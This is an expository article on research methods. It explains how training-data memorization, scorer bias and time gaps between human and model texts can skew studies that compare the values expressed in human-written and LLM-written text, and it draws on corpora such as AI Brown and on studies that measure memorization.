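# Memorization and temporal mismatch in comparisons of human and model-written text

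## How human and model-written texts are matched and compared for values

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People now use these models to draft news copy, essays and advice, and researchers want to know whether the resulting text expresses the same values as text that people write. For example, they ask whether it leans left or right, and whether it appeals more often to care or to authority and tradition. To find out, they usually score a body of model output and a body of human writing and compare the results. The human writing is called the reference corpus, and the model is called the generator.

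Memorization and temporal mismatch can distort comparisons of values in human and model-written texts. If the model's training data already contain the human texts, or close versions of them, its output may resemble them for that reason, and the study then overstates how similar the human and model-written texts are (similarity inflation). If the human texts come from a period whose values differ from those in the training data, or from norms the developer added later, part of the measured difference comes from this temporal mismatch.

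### Why the texts come in pairs

Early work on the politics of language models mostly relied on questionnaires. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, objected that a model's answers may not match the slant of the articles it writes, so they scored the articles themselves. Raw scores are hard to interpret because an article on gun control will score differently from a sports report whoever writes it, and classifiers trained on different data can score the same article differently. Trhlik and Stenetorp therefore matched each model-written article with a human-written one on the same story and recorded only the difference in score within each matched pair.

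Pairing human and model-written texts holds the topic constant. It also cancels any consistent bias in the scoring method. For example, if a classifier scores every text as slightly too left-wing, subtracting one text's score from the other's removes the error. This cancellation requires the bias to be the same for human and model-written prose, which is a substantial assumption because the two differ in style.

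### Pre-training, post-training and the training cutoff

A generator's tendencies come from two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given.

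In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the model further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between rival answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or on written principles that a model applies when it rates answers, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. The resulting instruction-tuned model treats any input as a request. Post-training also changes the model's prose. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found that base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used grammatical features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions used a dense, noun-heavy style. Trhlik and Stenetorp found a consistent political lean in instruction-tuned models that base models did not share. Researchers comparing values therefore have to specify whether they used a base or an instruction-tuned model.

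The training cutoff is the latest date of the text that, according to the developer, went into training.

### Three ways to prompt the generator

A researcher who wants a model to write a matching text for a human one must give the model some information about the human text. Methods differ in how much of that text they reveal.

The matching method that gives the model the most human text is to supply the opening and ask for the rest. Reinhart and colleagues took 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave the model the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second chunk. This gives a close match in topic, genre and voice. But 500 words of an author's prose also carry the author's attitudes, so some of the agreement in values may come from the prompt.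 A long verbatim passage is also a strong cue for recall if the model was trained on the text.

Prompting a model with a summary reveals less of the original article. Trhlik and Stenetorp took 2,100 news articles with summaries written by journalists or editors, and asked nine models to write a 250-word article from each summary. Each model wrote a neutral, a left-wing and a right-wing version, for a total of 56,700 texts. In a recent test by The Economist, quoted in Gruber (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rewrote the magazine's articles from summaries without consulting the web. Those summaries were AI-generated, so one model had already chosen what was important before another wrote the article. Journalists' summaries have a similar weakness, since they can pass on the original's slant along with its facts.

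The simplest prompt is just a title or a question. Reinhart and colleagues used an existing set of scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from the papers' titles alone. The fullest example for values is a study of moral advice, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), in which Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from other users. They then asked models for a verdict and a reason, once for each human reply, without including any part of the human answer in the prompt. The match is still imperfect because people had replied to the original post, while the models received a paraphrase generated with GPT-4o-mini to discourage recall of the forum.

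When a prompt gives little guidance, a generator uses its default length, tone and structure, so any distance from the human text includes the effect of those defaults. The wording of the prompt also causes some of the differences that a study attributes to the model. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators rewrote the prompts to draw more human-sounding text from the same models. Nineteen detection methods became less accurate on the new output, though differences in cultural nuance and structural variety remained.

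### How AI Brown was built

AI Brown is a large, public example of the opening-passage method. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) built it at Charles University in Prague for linguistic research, and they describe how in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. They assigned no value scores, but its pairs of human and model-written texts would work for any measurement on text.

The human texts come from the British English 2021 corpus (BE21). It follows the plan of the 1960s Brown Corpus, with 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, spread over 15 kinds of writing from press reports to romance fiction. Milička and colleagues used the first 500 words of each sample as the prompt and the remaining 1,500 or so as the human comparison text. The prompt length suited the oldest generator, OpenAI's davinci-002, which can hold only 2,049 tokens (words or word fragments) at once. In English, 500 words take up about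 670 tokens.

Base models received only the passage. Instruction-tuned models tended to summarize the passage or answer questions in it, so they also received an instruction to write at least five thousand words, which began "Please continue the text in the same manner and style". Most models wrote the whole set twice, once without randomness and once with randomness at its normal setting. The corpus has 32 parts and 27.7 million tokens, according to the Czech National Corpus' *AI-Brown* (2025) page.

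Cleaning model output can affect a comparison of values. Milička and colleagues removed refusals and chatty preambles but kept the different, apparently safer stories that models sometimes wrote instead of the requested continuation, treating them as evidence of post-training. Refusals were rare, at 1.6% or less in every part except the one that imitated ChatGPT's standing instructions, where they reached 7%. Reinhart and colleagues lost far more, keeping only the 8,290 of their 12,000 texts for which all six models had given usable output. If refusals cluster on violence or politics, the remaining pairs under-represent the subjects on which values are most likely to differ.

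Milička and colleagues chose BE21 partly for its range of genres. They also chose it because they took it to be older than 2021, and so probably all human-written, and because its modern English closely matches the language of training data. The corpus is slightly newer than they thought. Baker (2023), in *A year to remember?*, describes BE21 as texts published in 2021, and he writes in *A new addition to the Brown Family*, a blog post for the Lancaster University research centre CASS, that he collected them between the middle of 2021 and early 2022. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so the case for human authorship largely holds.

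BE21's resemblance to training data is a more questionable advantage. Baker collected the samples online, where developers also collect training data, so models may have been trained on them. In the companion paper *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) accept this possibility but consider it harmless because, they argue, models do not store texts word for word. They also report that no continuation reproduced an original exactly, but that check would not detect looser similarities.

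### From a text to a value score

A value score measures how strongly a text expresses a value or political position. The oldest automatic method counts how often the text uses words from a dictionary. According to *MoVa* (2025), the Moral Foundations Dictionary lists about 32 expert-chosen words for each of five areas of moral concern, such as care and authority. An extended version has 3,270 words, each with a probability of belonging to each area. Dictionaries need little computation and are easy to inspect, but they don't account for negation or irony, and *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) describes their precision as poor compared with that of trained language models.

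Trhlik and Stenetorp used two trained classifiers to score articles from −1 to +1. The score is the probability that an article is right-wing minus the probability that it is left-wing. In testing, one classifier erred to the left and the other to the right, and they averaged the results. Human coders can also score texts. In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) had teachers rate argumentative essays by students and ChatGPT, though for quality, not values.

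Language models increasingly do the scoring, and they may favour prose like their own. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) partly tests for this. People and models drew morals from stories, and a model marked each moral for the presence of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list. Model-written morals received more marks overall, whether GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash did the marking. The agreement between scorers is somewhat reassuring, but the model-written morals also came from GPT-4o and a Gemini model, so the test would not detect a preference that both model families share.

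Model-written morals under-represented power and achievement. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) supports this finding in a different genre, reporting lower scores on both values for model-written health articles.

### Measuring the distance between two texts

The simplest measure of similarity is the share of word sequences in the model text, each four words long, say, that also occur in the matched human text. Long shared sequences suggest copying, but short ones are often weak evidence of it. For example, *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in its model-written corpus and 870 times in its human one.

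Embedding similarity looks past exact wording. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, placed so that texts with similar content lie close together. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(h, m) = (h · m) / (|h| |m|)

Here h is the vector of the human text and m is that of the model text; a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished human texts, and the score stayed high for all three. But it is hard to tell what makes a score high. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes the same criticism of MAUVE, a related measure for whole corpora. Two articles about the same strike, one supporting the union and the other the employer, may well have similar vectors.

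For values the most direct measure is the average difference in value score over all n pairs:

D = (1/n) × Σ [score(model textᵢ) − score(human textᵢ)]

A negative D in Trhlik and Stenetorp's score means that the generator moved the articles to the left, but D alone doesn't show whether the shift is large enough to matter. Milička and colleagues faced this problem when comparing style. They measured how much the second part of each sample differs from the first, then divided the model's average difference by the standard error of the differences in human texts. They needed this comparison because human authors also shifted between the two parts of a single text, by 1.5 points on a scale from involved to purely informational prose. The same division would work for value scores.

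An average can also hide a difference in spread. In the study by Russo and colleagues, people and models shared nine of their ten most frequent values, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with only 35.2% for people.

### The dates that matter

Every matched pair has four dates: when the person wrote the human text, when the generator's training data end, when post-training took place, and when the researcher generated the model text. Developers seldom publish the date of post-training. It usually takes place between the data cutoff and the model's release, and an update can add more post-training under the same product name, so a careful study records the exact version and the day of generation. For AI Brown, which is compared with human texts from 2021, Milička and colleagues give the following dates.

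| Generator | Stated cutoff | Release | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 (base) | June 2021 | August 2023 | June 2024 |
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | June 2023 | July 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | March 2024 | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | not disclosed | February 2025 | May 2025 |

Going by the stated cutoff dates, davinci-002's training data could have included only BE21 texts that appeared in the first half of 2021, and GPT-4's only those from the first nine months. The whole corpus predates the cutoffs for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. The risk that the training data included the reference texts therefore differs between generators. These comparisons are approximate, because a model's effective cutoff for a given source can differ from the stated one. The later generators are also further in time from 2021,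 and texts from that year reflect its particular concerns. Baker found the word COVID in 114 of the 500 samples. Newer human texts would reduce the gap in time, but some of them may be machine-written.

The time gap between human and model-written texts can be far greater. The fiction in Reinhart and colleagues' main corpus comes from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and CMU Statistics' *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* page notes that such works typically date from before the 1930s. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in 2024, was one of the models that continued these stories. Because the books are freely available, the models have probably seen them in training, and nearly a century of changing values separates the two texts in each pair. A value score for such a pair would mix both problems, since memorization would make the texts more alike and the time gap would make them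 more different.

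## How exposure to the human texts raises measured similarity

Researchers can easily suspect that a generator trained on the Project Gutenberg novels, but they usually can't tell whether it trained on a recent news article or essay. The effect of training on a text can range from whole copied paragraphs to no measurable change in the output. Whether the added similarity is an error depends on the research question.

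### From copied sentences to a familiar genre

The simplest way exposure can raise similarity is for a model to reproduce a text it was trained on. If a model has trained on many copies of an article and is then given the opening, its most probable continuation may be the rest of the article. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested for this in GPT-Neo, a family of open models, by giving a model the start of passages from its training data and taking its most probable token at every step. A passage counted as memorized if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly.

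This test is strict because the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly that product shrinks. A model that gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% chance produces all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. So even a well-memorized passage may come out with a few words changed when a researcher generates text with some randomness.

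Models can reuse a novel's plot and characters with almost no shared wording. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) asked models to write an original story from an opening based on an event in a well-known novel, then counted how many of the novel's events and characters appeared. In a separate test, they supplied 200 words of a novel and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 almost word for word. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), did this in only 0.2% of tests, but 2.3% of its stories shared more than five events with the novel, and 4.5% used more than three of its characters, not counting those in the prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the three figures were 10.5%, 6.9% and 15.6%. The rates can't be ranked against each other because their thresholds differ. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports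 that the non-verbatim output of commercial models also often repeated a book's plot elements, themes and character names.

A generator can also recall what an article reported and concluded, then express it in different words. For example, if a prompt summarizes an article about a strike, a generator trained on the article may add the union leader's complaint even though the summary left it out. The two texts then share a choice of sources as well as a topic. This can happen even if the training data contain only a reworded version of the article. For *Hubble*, a set of open models for studying memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of invented biographies and could still extract the personal details. There is less evidence about whether generators recall stance. Chen and colleagues counted events and characters in fiction, but a model that recalls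 a plot may not recall the author's attitude to it.

A model can imitate a known author without remembering the text under comparison. If it trained on hundreds of pieces by one columnist, it may pick up her habitual judgments and apply them to a subject she wrote about after the training cutoff. An experiment by Wei and colleagues gives limited support for this. They inserted chat dialogues under randomly assigned usernames into training data and tested whether a model could pick the right description of a username's owner from ten options. The task was difficult but possible. This shows only that models can attach traits to a name, since picking a description is much easier than writing a column in someone's style.

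A model trained on many editorials writes text that reads like an editorial, so its output will overlap somewhat with any given human editorial, even one it was not trained on. Carlini and colleagues estimated this kind of background overlap by giving their test passages to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%.

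### Exposure to a text, its author or its genre

If a researcher wants to know which way a model's articles about new events will lean, exposure to the reference articles themselves is a source of error, because the model will have no finished article to recall when the next event happens. Exposure to the genre or to the authors' other work will still shape the new articles, so it is part of what the researcher is trying to measure.

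If the claim is that a model reaches the same judgments as a person independently, exposure to that person's other writing becomes a source of error, even if the model has seen none of the tested items. For example, a model that agrees with a newspaper's ethics columnist on letters it has never seen may have learned the answers from her earlier columns. If the claim is the broader one that a model would arrive at human-like values without learning them from human moral writing, exposure to the genre is also a source of error. No comparison using a model pre-trained on ordinary web text can test that broader claim.

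In some studies, even a model's exposure to the human text being compared is not a problem. For example, an audit of what readers receive when they ask a chatbot to write about a famous speech should include any memorized material from the speech, because readers will receive that too.

Treating item exposure separately makes sense only if it mostly affects the model's output on the exposed items. The evidence for this comes from test questions rather than essays. Wei and colleagues added benchmark questions and their answers to the training data and found that memorizing them did not reliably help with unseen questions of the same kind. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous sentences, the models did worse on slightly altered versions of memorized questions than on entirely new ones. If the same is true of essays, high similarity on memorized pairs is a poor guide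 to how the model will write on a new topic.

### Prompt length, repetition and model size

A title such as "The case for a carbon tax" fits thousands of articles. Each further sentence of a real opening rules out most of the alternatives, until the continuation in the training data may be the only likely one left. The largest GPT-Neo model that Carlini and colleagues tested, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages exactly when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. They had deliberately over-sampled duplicated text, which raised these rates. When they sampled the training data evenly, the same model completed only 7% of passages, even with about 950 tokens of prompt. *Shared Path* (2025) confirms the effect of prompt length in multilingual models, with a few exceptions. AI Brown's 500-word prompts are therefore long enough to be a strong cue.

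Putting other text in front of the passage doesn't reliably prevent recall. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models prefixes of 32, 64 or 128 tokens, with or without a retrieved document in front. The document mostly suppressed recall in borderline cases, while strongly memorized passages stayed recallable. It also made some passages newly recallable, though fewer than it suppressed. Its effect shrank as the prefix got longer. The study didn't test instructions, but its results give little reason to expect that a short request to continue the text would prevent recall in a study with 500-word prompts.

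Recall depends on where the prompt's text fell in the training sequence as well as on the prompt's length. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, mixing passages from Project Gutenberg into web text. When a prompt matched the very start of a training sequence, lengthening a short prompt reduced recall in the smaller models. When the prompt started even slightly later in the sequence, recall fell sharply and longer prompts helped. Developers often join several documents into one training sequence, so a researcher using a commercial model can't know where in the sequence a given article began. A long opening passage is still riskier in most cases, but a short one can also trigger recall.

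Models are especially likely to reproduce texts that have many copies in their training data. Cooper and colleagues extracted almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B using only the first few words of its first chapter. Xu and colleagues controlled the number of copies directly. None of their models showed verbatim recall beyond 50 tokens for passages that occurred fewer than eight times. At 128 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model, given a 50-token prompt, reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 passages.

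Wei and colleagues inserted texts up to 256 times and found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. With equal numbers of copies, their smaller model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the larger one showed only minor differences. This suggests that models memorize famous texts mainly because so many copies and quotations of them exist. A local news story that appeared on one website is therefore a much safer reference text than an agency report that hundreds of sites reprinted.

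Even a single copy of a text in the training data can have some effect. Wei and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to an inserted passage rose with fewer copies than a verbatim test needed to detect memorization. For some benchmarks, memorization began with one copy. A reference text can therefore shift the generator towards its wording even when a test for exact recall finds nothing.

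Model size adds to the risk. In the GPT-Neo family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages memorized by 19 percentage points in the duplicate-heavy sample. If a study finds that a larger generator writes more like people than a smaller one from the same family, better recall of the reference corpus is one possible reason. Newer models don't necessarily memorize more, because developers have also enlarged their training sets and removed duplicates. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family trained on a deduplicated and partly different collection, and found that even the 66-billion-parameter version memorized less of the test data than the smallest GPT-Neo. They couldn't tell whether the deduplication or the change of data was responsible.

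### How far the averages move

The effect on a study's average depends on how many pairs memorization affects and how strongly. Let m be the share of reference texts that the generator has memorized, S1 the average similarity in those pairs, and S0 the average in the rest. Then:

mean similarity = (1 − m) × S0 + m × S1 = S0 + m(S1 − S0)

The inflation is the last term, m(S1 − S0). If the generator has memorized 10% of the texts, and similarity is 0.95 for those and 0.60 for the others, the mean rises by 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035, from 0.600 to 0.635. A mild effect on many pairs can raise the mean as much as near-copying in a few. If similarity rose only from 0.60 to 0.70 in 35% of the pairs, the mean would rise by the same 0.035, and a search for copied passages would probably find nothing.

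Extraction rates are a poor substitute for m. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model completed the next 25 words, while a study such as AI Brown compares about 1,500 words per text. A model can get the first 25 words right and then diverge from the human text, which would raise the similarity of the full pair only slightly. The formula also assumes that memorized pairs would have scored S0 without exposure. That is doubtful for formulaic texts, which are easier to guess even without exposure. Following the GPT-2 comparison, researchers could avoid this problem by scoring the same texts with a similar model that did not train on them and using its result as the baseline.

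For value scores, the distortion is a shrunken gap. Let g be the true difference in value score between model and human texts, and suppose it is the same in every pair. Let c be the fraction of that difference that disappears when the generator has memorized the human text. Memorized pairs then show a gap of g(1 − c) and the others show g, so the average is:

observed gap = m × g(1 − c) + (1 − m) × g = g(1 − mc)

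With g = 0.20, m = 0.25 and c = 0.8, the observed gap is 0.20 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.16, a fifth smaller than the real gap. If c lies between 0 and 1, the proportion lost is at most m, so memorization of 5% of the corpus can reduce the measured size of a uniform gap by at most 5%.

This reassurance depends on the gap being uniform across pairs, and it may well not be. Suppose the memorized quarter consists of famous political essays with a true gap of 0.40, while the remaining pairs have a gap of about 0.13. The true average is still 0.20. But with c = 0.8, the measured gap for the memorized pairs is only 0.08, and the observed average falls to 0.12. Memorization hides two-fifths of the true difference in this case because it affects the pairs in which the human and model texts differ most.

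An average also hides how unevenly memorization is spread. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, while Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few, including *1984*, almost completely. Chen and colleagues' overlap scores were similarly uneven, with many low values and a few very high ones, so they reported the share of cases above a threshold instead of the mean. Researchers comparing values could do the same, or at least check whether a few pairs account for the measured similarity.

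### When the bias is small or reversed

A model can recall an article's facts without reproducing its author's stance. Chen and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its instruction-tuned version. Near-verbatim copying fell from 10.5% to 0.2% of tests, but the score for answering factual questions about the books fell only from 40.0 to 30.2 out of 100. If a tuned generator similarly retains much of a news article's content but seldom its wording, it may present the article's facts with a different slant. Embedding similarity would then rise, but c would stay close to zero and the value gap would barely shrink.

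Filters against copying have a similarly uneven effect. Chen and colleagues tested one that blocks any next token that would complete a word sequence from a protected text. In the base version of Llama 3 70B, the filter cut near-verbatim copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, but the share of stories with heavily overlapping events went from 6.9% to 7.2%. A researcher who looks only for copied strings would miss the overlap in events.

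Post-training can also make a generator's output less similar to a text it has memorized. If the model is trained to avoid reproducing well-known works, memorized pairs may end up less alike than other pairs, making S1 lower than S0 and the inflation negative. The value gap can widen in the same way. With g = 0.20, m = 0.25 and c = −0.4, the observed gap is 0.22. Some AI Brown models wrote safer stories instead of the requested continuation, which would also increase the distance from the human text, though Milička and colleagues do not link these substitutions to memorization.

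Failed recall may have the same effect. When the models that Xu and colleagues trained could not retrieve a passage they had seen, they often produced looping text that resembled human prose less. The problem was less pronounced in larger models, so it is probably a minor concern with today's leading systems.

### When the scoring model recognizes the text

Memorization can also affect the scoring. If a language model assigns the value scores, its training data may include the human article or a lot of commentary on the newspaper that published it. The model may then score the article partly by the newspaper's reputation. The matched model-written text has no such reputation, so the scorer's bias differs between the two texts, and subtracting one score from the other no longer removes it.

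Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, show that naming a statement's source can change how a model labels it. They repeated an experiment first run with human coders, using 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Two OpenAI models and two Llama models labelled each statement as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration, once without a party name and once with each of four party names attached. Adding the Greens' name to an otherwise identical statement raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9.

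Only the names of the parties at the two extremes had affected the human coders, but the centre-left and centre-right names also affected the language models. The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. In the one that allows a direct comparison with people, the Greens' name added about 46 points for the language models and 22 for the human coders. Either estimate is large enough to matter in a value comparison.

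Suppose a scorer recognizes 30% of the human articles as coming from a left-leaning newspaper and places each of them 0.10 too far to the left, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The average human score falls by 0.03, so the average difference D (model minus human) rises by 0.03, and the generator appears further to the right of the newspaper than it is. If the generator has copied an article closely enough for the scorer to recognize the copy too, both scores shift and the error partly cancels.

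Vallejo Vera and Driggers named the parties explicitly in this experiment. They did not test whether a model can identify a source from the wording alone and then adjust its score, so the effect may be much weaker once a researcher has removed bylines and outlet names. A difference in scores between outlets also doesn't show that the model recognized them. In *Exploring the Jungle of Bias* (2023), a language model scored Democratic debate speakers higher on average than Republican ones, but the researchers cautioned that part of the gap probably came from other attributes associated with party. Newspapers also differ in subject and style as well as politics, and a model that had never encountered either newspaper could score them differently for those reasons.

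## How much training text models reproduce in ordinary writing

Most tests of memorization prompt a model with a passage from its training data. Those tests may overstate how much copying occurs in a value comparison, where researchers ask for an essay or a news story and aren't trying to extract training data. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured copying in response to ordinary requests like these in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*.

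### Overlap with the web in everyday tasks

Aerni and colleagues put together 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, including satires, persuasive essays, film reviews, news stories and encyclopedia articles. They gave the prompts to eleven models released in 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. These companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers used a 10-terabyte collection of public web text ending in March 2022 as a stand-in. They calculated each answer's overlap rate, the share of its characters that fall within a string of at least 50 characters (about nine words) found verbatim in the collection. They discounted wording that the model could have taken from the prompt.

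The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for the Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Turning off the randomness in generation barely changed the results. Rates were similar in 72,839 real conversations between users and older chatbots, so the study's choice of prompts probably didn't cause the overlap.

Every model's output overlapped with text on the web at least three times as much in expository writing, such as tutorials and news, as in creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts contained no 50-character match. Long copied passages were rare in every type of writing. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. When asked for an encyclopedia article on black holes, Claude 3 Opus reproduced a 1,170-character passage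 from Wikipedia's article on the subject.

These rates measure memorization imprecisely. Some of the matching strings were distinctive, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Others were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which a model could produce without recalling any particular page. But exact matching misses copies with trivial changes. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to prevent a match. The web collection also leaves out private sources and everything published after March 2022.

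The overlap is measured against the whole web rather than one human text, which is the bigger limitation for a study of matched pairs. A 3,000-character article with a 10% overlap rate has 300 matching characters, in at most six separate strings that could come from six unrelated pages. Even the answers that matched the web almost completely often combined passages from several sources. A high overlap rate therefore doesn't mean that a model's article is close to the human article it is paired with. A close match is more likely when the human article is a standard source, as Wikipedia is for black holes.

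### How people compare on the same tasks

To find out how often people produce such matches, Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' cutoffs. The median overlap rate for people was zero in all three groups. Median rates for the models reached 7.5%, and the only models with a median of zero were OpenAI's GPT models when they wrote stories.

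Film reviews were an exception to the general pattern. The median human overlap rate was zero, but a few plagiarists raised the average to over 7%. Of the 135 human reviews that matched the web almost entirely (80% or more), 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites. Such copying is also a problem for reference corpora built from recent texts, since a review posted in 2024 may repeat one that the model trained on years earlier.

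The comparison with people suggests that models reuse existing wording more than human writers do. Memorization may be only part of the reason, since models may also tend to use conventional phrases. Consistent with this, Aerni and colleagues found that strings with a match on the web were more predictable to a small language model than strings without one.

Telling the models to produce text that nobody could find online reduced the average overlap rate for Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%. The rates for the GPT and Claude models fell by at least 3 percentage points. Some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. A researcher comparing values could add such an instruction, but a model told to be original may also take different positions, which could change the values being compared.

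### News about events before and after the cutoff

The study's comparison of news articles comes closest to isolating the effect of exposure. Aerni and colleagues wrote 20 prompts about events before the models' cutoffs, such as the 2017 British election, and 20 about events after the cutoffs, in 2024. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. They conclude that memorization significantly influences overlap, beyond the phrases that all news articles share.

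Part of this gap probably arises because the web collection stops in March 2022. It holds years of writing about the researchers' examples of known events, which took place between 2015 and 2018, but nothing written about the events of 2024. One matching string, from OpenAI's o1-preview, was "Prime Minister Theresa May's decision to call an". A model trained on the basic facts of the 2017 election could easily write this without having memorized any one article, and it would match because so many journalists wrote it too. An equally predictable phrase about a new minister in 2024 would have no match in the collection.

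The researchers also worded the prompts differently, asking for a "(fictional)" news article about the 2024 events but just a news article about earlier ones. Since models' creative writing overlaps much less with the web, that word may have lowered the rate for the 2024 events and made the gap look larger. But the Gemini models' cutoffs were unknown, so these models may have trained on reports of some supposedly unseen events, which would make the gap look smaller.

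Memorization probably still accounts for some of the difference. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's article on Catalonia's declaration of independence included a real remark by Mariano Rajoy, then Spain's prime minister, which is hard to explain without exposure to news reports. But the factor of two is more likely to overstate the effect of memorization than understate it, and it is based on only 20 prompts per group. A human baseline would help settle this, but the study has none for news. If articles that journalists wrote in 2024 about the 2017 election also overlapped with the collection twice as much as their articles on current events, the collection's end date could explain the whole gap.

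### Exposure without copying

A model can train on a source and still write quite differently from it. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had five instruction-tuned models from Meta's Llama family and the French company Mistral write new versions of three bodies of human text, of a kind that developers often train on. The models completed each Wikipedia article from its first 256 words and each news article from its first 180. For questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, they received only the title. The Wikipedia set contained about 6.4 million articles.

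Ju and colleagues compared the Llama output with the originals on a standard readability score and four measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases are nested. Across the three sources and five measures, the Llama output varied less than the human text in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, the depth of sentence structure in forum answers, the spread was about the same. In 12 of the comparisons, the human scores had a long tail of unusually complex text, and in nine of those the tail was shorter in the model's version. The averages often changed too. By the readability score, the Llama versions of Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals, while the forum answers, which were already simple, became simpler.

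Differences in length don't explain all of this. Llama 2's Wikipedia articles averaged 821 words, compared with 442 for the originals. A longer article's readability score averages over more sentences, which could make the scores cluster more tightly. But the scores of the models' forum answers also clustered more tightly, even though those answers were much shorter than the human ones.

Training on the articles and seeing a long passage from each in the prompt were therefore not enough to make the models' writing match the originals. Exposure may still have brought the output closer to the originals, but the study can't show whether it did because it had no comparison group of texts that the models hadn't trained on. Ju and colleagues also didn't look for copied passages. If the models had reproduced 1% of the Wikipedia articles in full, they would have made about 64,000 copies, but the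 overall distributions would barely change. A clear difference between the averages for two corpora is thus not evidence that none of the pairs contain memorized text.

Some of the differences involve values. Ju and colleagues noticed when reading the output that Llama 2 added value judgments to Wikipedia articles, which are required to be neutral. Its article on the letter A, for example, concludes that A is "an important and versatile letter". In news articles, the Llama models inserted more quotations from famous people, including Warren Buffett and David Cameron, than the originals had. The researchers didn't count these changes, so the evidence is only suggestive. But such additions could widen the gap in value scores between a model's article and its human original, even if the model trained on the original.

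### How much of whole books and articles models retain

The main measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because researchers can calculate the probability that such a model assigns to a given passage. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books almost completely, but they estimate that it memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books.

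The table below compares a very popular book with a less well-known fantasy novel. For each model, it gives the share of each book that lies within 50-token passages the model has at least a 1% chance of reproducing exactly when given the 50 tokens before them. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
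| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Models of similar size can retain very different amounts of the same book. With a lower threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B retained about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B retained about 6% and DeepSeek V1 67B about 4%. Newer Llama models typically retained more of a given book than older ones of similar size. A researcher therefore can't use one model's result for a text as an estimate for another model.

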